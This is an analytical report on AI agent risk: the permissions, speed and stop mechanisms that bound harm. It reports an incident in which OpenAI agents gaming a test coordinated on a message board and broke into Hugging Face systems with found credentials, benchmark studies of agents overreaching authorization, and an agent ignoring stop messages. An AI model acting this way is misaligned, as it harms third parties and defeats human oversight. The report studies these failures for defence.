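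These actions are strong evidence that the agents could alter some internal systems, but much weaker evidence that a malicious change would have reached the public, because it might have failed a review or set off an alarm. Some of the agents' access was also limited. In one cluster, their administrator-level credential let them view resources but not change them. When a GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried to use one server's credentials to read more of the system, it was denied access.

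The reassuring findings also have limits. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that attackers may have been able to change software even if no altered package shipped, and that data can leave without appearing in the logs investigators reviewed. The agents' narrow aim of passing a test probably also limited the damage. A criminal with the same credentials might have tried to sell the data or sabotage the service.

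The harm was only partly reversible, because Hugging Face could replace a stolen password but could not be sure of recovering every copy of its code.

### What permissions, speed and numbers contributed

OpenAI granted the agents few permissions. An analyst who listed them would have estimated each agent's blast radius as one sandbox, plus whatever it could do through the software service. That service was the weak point because every agent could reach it and it could reach the internet. The agents then gained further permissions from credentials that strangers had left exposed online. Inside Hugging Face, a server that processed users' datasets held credentials for other systems, so breaking into it gave the agents a way into those systems. Each credential they found widened the blast radius, and a list of their initial permissions would have missed nearly all of it.

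The agents' speed mattered most once they were inside Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, from Saturday afternoon to early Sunday, they went from running a command on one server to having high-level control in several clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests its weekend response had been too slow.

Speed is a weaker explanation for what happened at OpenAI, because people had time to intervene. The first note came in May, 60 days before the breach, and the new message board was active for the last two and a half days before the breach. But the people who saw the early signs didn't stop the tests, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in July.

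Having many agents helped mainly because they shared what they found. One agent found the user credentials and later obtained the first confidential data. Another repeated this and posted instructions, and a third was the first to run commands on a server. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

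The large number of agents also caused confusion. Agents duplicated work and got in each other's way, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and nobody has established why. Recorded actions that day fell to about half the previous day's total. This is consistent with the number of agents driving the attack, but the agents were also finding little of use by then.

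The 700 agents failed together partly because of the message board and partly because of what they had in common. Nearly all ran on the same model, many had impossible tasks, and they shared a mistaken theory about the scorer. Multiplying one agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face by the number of agents would have given a reasonable estimate of the average number of attackers, but assuming the agents acted independently would have badly underestimated the chance of hundreds attacking at once.

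### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, the extent of the security breach or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim about monitoring.

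The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They could not read them all, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had been acting maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not notice their AI agents deliberately lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it.

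The figures of about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages are fairly reliable. To check whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Explanations of why agents joined, or how well they worked together, deserve less confidence because they depend more on the AI agents' summaries.

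OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say they disclosed in the report any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but the agreed scope excluded whether the agents had attacked other targets through the same message board or would have done something worse in different circumstances.

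## How do permissions affect the harm an agent can do?

OpenAI's agents started with few permissions and gained more from credentials they found. Many other agents have wide access from the start because the people who install them grant it. Permissions matter to a forecast mainly because they affect how much damage an agent can do. If an agent's account cannot delete records, and the agent finds no other way to get access, a mistake by the model won't delete them.

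### Where wide access comes from

The simplest way for an agent to get broad permissions is for a user to share their own login. Instacart's security chief, interviewed in Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, ranks giving an agent all of one's own access among the most dangerous habits.

An agent can also inherit the access of an existing program. *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, describes a team that spends two weeks setting limits for its new agent. The agent may read tickets and edit a separate branch of the code, but it must stay away from the live system. However, it runs inside an older application and uses that application's service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The team hasn't changed the account's permissions, so if the account can change the live system, the agent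 can too.

Old accounts tend to hold more access than anyone remembers granting. OODA Loop's *AI Agents Aren’t Creating Security Problems. They’re Revealing Them* lists some usual causes: staff copy one employee's permissions to the next, people change roles and keep their old access, and nobody reviews files that someone meant to share only temporarily. Approval buttons can also add permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of approval designs, points out that an "always allow" option reduces interruptions but silently widens what the agent can do unchecked.

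Tools can also combine into an ability that nobody meant to grant. Suppose a firm lets an agent read a mailbox and fetch web pages. Neither tool sends messages, but a web address can contain text, so the agent can send a confidential email to whoever runs a site by copying it into the address of a page it requests. An attacker can also use this pair of tools by hiding instructions to the agent in a web page. An analyst who reviews the tools one at a time will miss both problems.

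A single tool can be almost as open-ended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

### Least privilege and the kinds of action

The standard remedy is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Under this rule, the agent that merges duplicate customer entries would get permission to search and merge records, but not to export them or edit invoices. The database enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model misreads its instructions.

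A sensible limit depends on the kind of action, because people can undo some kinds much more easily than others.

| Action | What can go wrong | How far people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Private data leaks; passwords in the data open other systems | They can replace passwords but can't recall a leaked secret |
| Changing | Records or settings become wrong | Fully, if the system keeps old versions and someone notices |
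| Spending | Money goes out, up to the balance or limit | Sometimes, through a refund; rarely for cryptocurrency |
| Publishing or sending | False or private material reaches other people | They can remove the original but not every copy |
| Deleting | Data disappears | Only with a backup |

Of the permissions an agent can have, reading is the hardest to notice in use, because it doesn't change the data. It can also increase the range of systems an agent can harm, as it did when Anthropic's agents found working tokens in other organisations' files. Yet read access looks like the safest permission, and firms often grant it freely.

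### What agents can now do

The best evidence on the abilities people are giving agents comes from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human checkers agreed with 81% of these labels.

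Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50%, and nearly all downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that could take actions. The growth of general-purpose tools makes blast radius harder to estimate because a browser tool, unlike a calendar tool, can affect any site where the agent can log in.

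The number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein estimates that the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have spread about as fast as other public tools. The absolute number still matters for forecasting, especially because Stein finds a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are hard to reverse.

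These figures describe what people install, which is only a rough guide to what they use. Stein had download data for 3,854 of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Software and IT servers made up 90% of the downloads, so the shift may mostly reflect programmers trying things out. The count also leaves out tools that firms build privately.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

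### How often agents go beyond their authorization

Wide permissions lead to harm only when an agent uses them badly. AuthorizationBench, a test by Zhang and colleagues, measures how often agents take actions that their permissions allow but that they aren't authorized to take.

The researchers began with 44 documented cases of overreach from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which action went too far. In one case, a user tells the agent to consult an online forum to find out why a program won't compile. An agent that posts the user's confidential code there has overreached, even if it finds the right fix. The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The simulated environment never blocked the overreach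 and always left an authorized way to finish.

Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 1,315 of the runs, or 19.2%. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness also affected the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overreach.

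Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% involved overreach, about the same as the overall rate, so a firm can't detect overreach by checking only whether the agent completed the task.

On average, agents overreached about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). But high effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%.

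Higher stakes did not make agents reliably more careful either. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks in which overreaching would cause direct harm, such as lost data or money, in only one version. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when overreaching would cause direct harm. These results give little support for assuming, in the expected-harm formula, that the probability of a harmful action falls as its severity rises.

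Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. In 87 further pairs of tasks, one version contained malicious text with either an instruction to overreach or a forged approval for it. The other contained an everyday pressure, such as an authorized route that took more steps than a shortcut, or an old instruction that still seemed to apply. Agents overreached in 17.6% of the malicious runs and 23.5% of the benign ones. The gap may exist because developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted instructions. A forecast that covers only attacks would leave out a large part of the problem.

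Agents overreached less in runs where they consulted the user. They asked something before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overreached in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Forcing agents to ask might not produce the same one-third reduction, because the agents chose when to ask and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. The simulated user was also told to refuse every overreach an agent proposed, and real users are more obliging. Many of the questions also came too late to prevent overreach. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the overreaching runs, but in 214 of these it asked only after it had first overreached.

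### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. This applies only to tasks like those in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, where every task is based on a known failure and contains a pressure towards overreach. Nobody knows what share of everyday tasks contain such a pressure. Assuming agents overreach only under that pressure, and then at the benchmark's rate, the overall rate would be 3.8% if one everyday task in five contained it and 0.04% if one in 500 did.

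The test could also miss overreach. The judge checked only for the actions the designers had specified for each task. Runs also had a limit of five minutes and 35 steps, so problems that develop over hours or days could not appear.

Even on similar tasks, an agent's rate of overreach can differ widely from the 19% average. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, and overreach occurred at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. If every run carried the same independent 19% risk, the figure would be about 47%, so the same agents evidently tend to overreach repeatedly on the same tasks. A firm that gives its agent one repetitive job may therefore see a rate near zero or far above 19%.

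*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates of overreach on a second benchmark. It tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a laborious authorized route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it can also search private customer histories and a manager's mailbox. The more capable models overreached in 43% to 61% of runs.

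The choice of tasks explains at least part of the difference from AuthorizationBench. Cao and colleagues' automated check accepted a task only if agents overreached in at least two of eight trial runs, which filters out tasks that agents handle well. They call the result a stress test and say it does not estimate how common overreach is in ordinary use.

Cao and colleagues also found that models which completed more tasks overreached more, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship in AuthorizationBench. Cao and colleagues included some weak models, which may explain the difference, because an agent that does very little has few chances to overreach. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% of its tasks and overreached in 3% of runs. The Qwen models all completed at least 90% of their tasks, and their overreach rates ranged from 43% to 61% with no clear link to ability.

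The overreach was mostly unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of the tasks. That figure is stronger evidence than the design of the tasks, because a reviewer who checked 20 of them judged the authorized route feasible in only 14.

Every model overreached most often by collecting data the task did not require, usually in the first half of the run. The premature reads in Zhao and Lin fit this pattern. This suggests that the most common kind of overreach is also the one firms are least likely to notice.

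### Human approval as a limit

Many firms rely on a person to approve an agent's actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three forms of approval on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

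One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model screened the actions, let eight through and referred ten to the person. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set beforehand |
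|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even the most successful group allowed 40% of the overreaching actions. In the second group, the screening model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. The rule-setters did worst because they mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the requests arrived. After Yan corrects for the number of comparisons, the rule-setters did significantly worse than the first group but not the second.

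Participants did not seem to weigh whether they could undo an action. In the first group, 12 of the 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and the same number approved buying $12 of travel insurance. They were warier of publishing, and only seven let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

These percentages shouldn't be used directly in a forecast. Yan counts everything beyond the assigned tasks as overreach, so the results don't separate participants who approved something carelessly from those who changed their minds. Someone who approves travel insurance, for example, may want it, and has arguably authorized it by saying yes. The participants also had no money or data of their own at stake.

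However, the experiment lasted about 11 minutes, and attention fades over longer periods. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. According to the blog Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test on dangerous commands caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier model that reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

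Anthropic used its test data to argue for replacing manual review with automatic review, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the fall in attention is plausible, and other work describes the same habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

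Refusing a request may not stop an agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. Approval may work better when people judge a whole plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, though some rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

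### What a cap does to the records example

Human approval reduces the probability of a harmful action by the share of such actions that reviewers catch. It doesn't limit how much damage a missed action can do, because that action can still affect anything the agent can access.

The records example assumes that the firm's 1,000 agents start 36.5 harmful sequences a year and that each sequence damages 100 records at $10 a record. Permissions determine whether the damage is limited to 100 records. If the firm gives each agent access only to the 100 records on its list for the day, one failure can cost at most $1,000. If every agent can reach all 1,000,000 records, one failure can cost as much as $10 million.

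If one harmful sequence in 1,000 continued through the entire database when the agent had full access, the firm would lose the database about once every 27 years on average.

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Most one failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, no approval | $401,000 | $10 million |
| Full access, people catch 13.6% | $347,000 | $10 million |
| Full access, people catch 60% | $161,000 | $10 million |
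| Access to 100 records per agent | $36,500 | $1,000 |

The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the averages for full access depend heavily on it. The $1,000 cap holds regardless of that figure and of what starts the failure, including causes nobody has listed.

The cap no longer holds if the agent finds credentials for a more powerful account, as OpenAI's agents did. It also covers only the cost of repairing records, so an agent that leaked 100 customers' details could cost the firm much more than $1,000. The cap applies to one failure at a time, so the total cost of a fault that affects many agents at once can exceed it.

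### Do agents only inherit existing risks?

Some security writers think the discussion of agents is misdirected because the real problem is old, sloppy access control. Cosgrove (2026) states this view in the title of *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. OODA Loop similarly argues that agents expose, rather than create, years of accumulated shortcuts.

Permissions largely determine how far the damage from an agent can spread. An agent on an employee's account can reach whatever the employee can reach, so a firm that removed unnecessary permissions before installing agents would have much less to fear from them. The credentials that OpenAI's agents found at Hugging Face, for example, were there before the agents arrived.

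The argument is much weaker on the probability of harm. An employee may have access to thousands of confidential files for years and never open them, through lack of time, interest or nerve. OODA Loop itself says that agents remove the friction that kept sensitive information buried and can exploit old shortcuts at machine speed. If the same access now leads to harm more often, the risk has gone up even though the permissions have not changed. The summary of Cosgrove's article concedes most of this when it says that agents "amplify" existing risks.

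CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five partner agencies and said that the autonomy and interconnectedness of agents "introduce new cybersecurity risks". Its first example is privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains more access than it should have, but security engineers have dealt with that for decades. Prompt injection also resembles an older problem, since fraudsters have long used email to trick employees into misusing their access. The newer risk seems to be that software can go beyond an instruction because a shortcut was available, even with no attacker and no programming error.

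A direct test would give people and agents identical accounts and tasks and compare how often they overreach. AuthorizationBench had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether agents overreach more often than people. For now, an analyst can use the existing account's permissions to estimate how much damage an agent could do, but should not assume that the agent will use those permissions as rarely or as carefully as the account's previous holder did.

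### What firms lose by cutting access

In the survey that Zorz reports, most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, which made it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says firms leave permissions broad because it is hard to know what a new agent will need and they are reluctant to disrupt something useful. Firms plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, Nandakumara told Zorz, but they rarely reach that point.

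Restricting an agent's permissions is inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic also reports that business customers who let its classifier approve actions submit about 25% more code changes than other customers. This is weak evidence about permissions because customers chose the setting themselves, and the keener users who chose it may already have been more productive. The gain also comes from fewer interruptions rather than wider access.

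Some safeguards reduce overreach mostly by making the agent worse at its job. When Cao and colleagues had one model write a plan before acting on it, the share of runs with overreach fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs without overreach also fell, from 94% to 23%. Anyone claiming that a restriction makes agents safer should therefore report both overreach and task success.

Limiting permissions by type of action can avoid much of this loss. An agent that merges records rarely needs to spend money, and a spending limit hardly restricts an agent whose normal purchases are far below it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. In guidance quoted by the newsletter TinyFish, the six agencies advise firms to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until evaluation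 methods mature.

No set of permissions can match an authorization exactly. An agent that tidies an inbox needs the ability to delete messages, but permissions can't restrict it to the messages its owner wouldn't miss. Summer Yue's agent needed to be able to delete messages for the job it was eventually supposed to do. To limit the harm from this kind of overreach, the firm has to rely on quantity limits, backups, and an agent that asks at the right moment.

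A firm should accept more inconvenience from a limit that prevents a larger loss. In the records example, full access adds about $365,000 a year to the average loss, or one cent for each of the 36.5 million changes. The daily lists of 100 records therefore save the firm money on average if the delays and administration they cause cost less than one cent per change. A firm that could not survive a $10 million loss should be willing to pay more.

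## How does speed affect the harm an agent can do?

An agent's permissions set the most that one failure can cost. How much of that maximum a firm loses depends on how fast the agent does damage and how long it takes to stop. At a steady rate,

damage = rate of harmful action × time to detect and stop it, up to the blast radius

A faster agent leaves less time to respond before it does a given amount of damage. Suppose an agent in the records example can reach all 1,000,000 records and starts damaging 10 of them a second. After five minutes it has damaged 3,000 records, which cost $30,000 to repair. After an hour it has damaged 36,000, which cost $360,000.

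| How the agent does the damage | Records damaged in 5 minutes | Records damaged in 1 hour | Time to damage every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 records a second | 3,000 | 36,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 records a second | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes |
| One command covering every record | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Almost none |

When an agent with full access processed 10 records a second, one harmful sequence in 1,000 ran through the entire database, which brought the average loss to $401,000 a year. If the firm always stopped such a sequence within an hour, the average would fall to about $49,600. Stopping it within five minutes would lower the average only slightly more, to $37,600.

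At 1,000 records a second, cutting the response time from three hours to one saves nothing, because the agent has damaged every record after 17 minutes. Cutting it from one hour to five minutes saves $7 million. If a single command does all the damage, no response is fast enough to limit it. The example's ordinary failures also end before anyone can react, because an agent working at 10 records a second damages 100 records in ten seconds. Faster detection therefore barely reduces the original $36,500 a year.

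### Noticing, understanding, deciding and stopping

To stop an agent, someone or something has to notice a sign of trouble, understand it, decide to intervene and carry out the stop. The total delay is the sum of the times these steps take, so speeding up one step saves at most the time that step takes. If noticing takes 10 minutes and the other steps take 50, an instant alarm prevents a sixth of the damage, assuming damage accumulates at a steady rate.

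Noticing takes time even for software, because a monitor has to tell a fault from normal variation. Nagaraj and Lee model a monitor that checks an agent at regular intervals and raises an alarm once it has enough evidence. The average delay is

delay = interval × (½ + ln(1/α) / D)

where α is the tolerated level of false alarms and D measures the evidence that each check adds. In their example, a trading agent drifts towards a limit on its borrowing that it will reach in 20 seconds. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, with α at 0.001 and D at 0.2. It needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, and another 0.05 seconds to react, so it stops the drift in time.

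With a check every 30 seconds, the same formula gives a delay of about 17 minutes. Even a detector that recognised the fault at its first check would be too late about a third of the time. Tolerating more false alarms by raising α to 0.1 shortens the delay to 1.2 seconds in the original example, but each false alarm interrupts useful work.

Some faults don't change anything the monitors measure. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent performs its usual number of destructive operations on the main copy of the code instead of a scratch copy, the count stays normal. Adding more monitors that count the same thing would not help.

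People can also see a problem and still not act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and became trapped. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which required no permission or expertise to use. He died ten days later. A firm that installs a similar button for its agents shortens only the last of the four steps.

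### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 a software fault cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of trading. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. A later change had disconnected the old code from the function that checked whether an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost an average of about $10 million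 a minute.

Knight had problems at all four steps. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system continued to trade.

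In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic block after one minute would have kept them to about $10 million.

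### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, a fall in share prices had tested an automatic block of this kind. *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation paper from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reports that an automated order led to an extreme price fall in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Major share indices lost more than 5% within minutes.

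In testimony to the US Senate for CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, Duffy (2010) described a drop of 12.75 points, or about 1%, in roughly half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading sooner than any person could have responded.

According to CME Group, the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began and then recovered, while the stock market, which had no equivalent mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME gave its pause some of the credit for the recovery, but it had an interest in saying so, and a single episode cannot establish the cause. The episode does show that pausing one market may not stop a fall in a closely linked one.

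### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's system could trade far more than its customers had asked for, much as an agent using someone else's login can do far more than its task requires. Knight also left the system running while it looked for the cause of the problem, a mistake that people supervising agents could easily repeat. The SEC's warning that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" applies to agents as well as trading systems.

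AI agents usually act far more slowly than trading software, because a model has to generate each request. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents together averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds, while Knight's system made about 16,000 trades in the same length of time. But a single agent action may start a script that runs at full machine speed, so a forecast based on the number of model requests could badly underestimate the rate of damage.

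Knight's fault should have been easier to detect than many agent failures. Its system repeated the same error millions of times, and the SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. An agent's harmful actions may all look different, and the agent may try another route when something blocks the first. Financial exchanges can also pause a whole market and sometimes cancel trades afterwards, but nobody has that power over every website and service an agent might use.

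### Rate limits, cut-offs, delays and backups

The CFTC argued that markets had to re-evaluate controls designed for human judgment and speed. It considered several measures, including limits on message rates and order sizes, automatic trading pauses, and rules for cancelling trades. Similar controls can limit the damage from agents.

**A rate limit** slows the damage. Each agent in the records example normally makes 100 changes a day. If the database accepted only one change every ten seconds from each agent, an agent could still finish its daily work in 17 minutes, but one that went wrong would damage 360 records in an hour instead of 36,000. The limit must count records rather than commands, because one command can change every record.

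**An automatic cut-off** stops the agent without waiting for a person. If the database blocked an agent's account after 200 changes in a day, the agent could damage at most 200 records that day, at a cost of $2,000, even if nobody noticed the damage for weeks. The firm would still have to deal with the occasional busy day when an agent legitimately needed to make more than 200 changes.

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes permanent. Suppose each record deleted from the database can be recovered for an hour, and an agent deletes 10 records a second. If the firm stops the agent and halts the final erasure within that hour, it loses nothing permanently. If it takes two hours, it permanently loses the 36,000 records deleted in the first hour. A delay doesn't help if nobody checks in time. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia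 police.

A backup makes damage reversible, but restoring it often discards legitimate changes made since the copy was taken. If the firm restores last night's copy of the whole database, it could lose up to 100,000 of them. The firm also still needs to detect damage promptly. If it keeps copies for seven days and discovers the damage on the eighth, it may have no clean copy left. The agent must also lack permission to delete the backups.

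### Does a stop command reach actions already under way?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez argues that a button is not enough for agents, because several parties share control over them and stopping them at one point may leave activity running elsewhere.

Sending the model a message to stop only adds another instruction, and Summer Yue's agent continued deleting emails after receiving several such messages. Shutting down the harness is more reliable because the model can then make no more requests. But the database may still be carrying out the last command it received, a script may be running on another server, and the agent may have scheduled a job for tomorrow. The damage can continue until someone finds and cancels each of these separately and revokes any credentials the agent used or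 copied. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used an application on another company's cloud as their base, so programs they had started there could have kept running after a shutdown at OpenAI.

Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause damage. For example, shutting it down halfway through merging two customer records may leave both incomplete. The AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is or who may order the stop. Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

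Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system rather than the legal authority. A stop that works early can prevent the harm and keep the case out of the collection, so the 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop mechanisms.

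### Can monitoring prevent irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring an agent while it runs cannot reduce the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. In their model, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate Λ (lambda), so the probability of at least one during a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

If catastrophes happen once per century on average, the probability of at least one in ten years is about 9.5%. The formula for this probability doesn't include the number of monitors, how often they check, or their power to intervene. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only way to lower the probability is prevention, which means making the agent unable to take the dangerous action.

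This conclusion follows almost immediately from Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions that the irreversible action takes no time and that nothing the monitors do affects Λ. Their simulation also generates the timing of catastrophes independently of the controls, so its agreement with the formula is no additional evidence. They acknowledge that the result depends on this assumption.

The assumption often fails, because agents may give warning signs before doing something irreversible. OpenAI's agents had been using their new message board for two and a half days before they first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. Pausing an agent at the first warning sign lowers Λ, even if the irreversible action would be instantaneous.

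The model also treats a catastrophe as a single event, but irreversible harm can build up. If an agent emails 10 customer records a second to a stranger, nobody can take back the emails already sent, but stopping the agent after five minutes limits the leak to 3,000 records, compared with 36,000 after an hour.

In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, catastrophes cause an average loss of about $148,000 over the worst 1% of runs, while the firm's limit is $2,500. They assume that neither review nor reversibility affects catastrophes, so no amount of either can bring the loss within the limit.

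They acknowledge that this result weakens if review can block a catastrophic action with probability q, which leaves a fraction 1 − q of the loss. With their numbers, reviewers would have to block more than 98% of catastrophic actions to meet the limit. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the company's own test. That rate would cut the $148,000 to about $16,000, which is still more than six times the limit.

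Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitors can sometimes intercept an action that takes time to become irrevocable. If the delay is longer than the time needed to detect and react, the action becomes much like a reversible one. Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But a payment held for 24 hours still goes out if nobody examines it or if the reviewer approves it by mistake. A delay therefore needs good monitoring, whereas removing the permission to pay works without monitoring, as long as the agent cannot regain that permission.

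### Automated defence is fast too

Defenders can also use fast software. Perez notes that Hugging Face's security team and the company's own agents stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from. Knight's staff failed to act before they fully understood the cause of their own problem. Software can restore a database or replace stolen passwords far faster than people can by hand.

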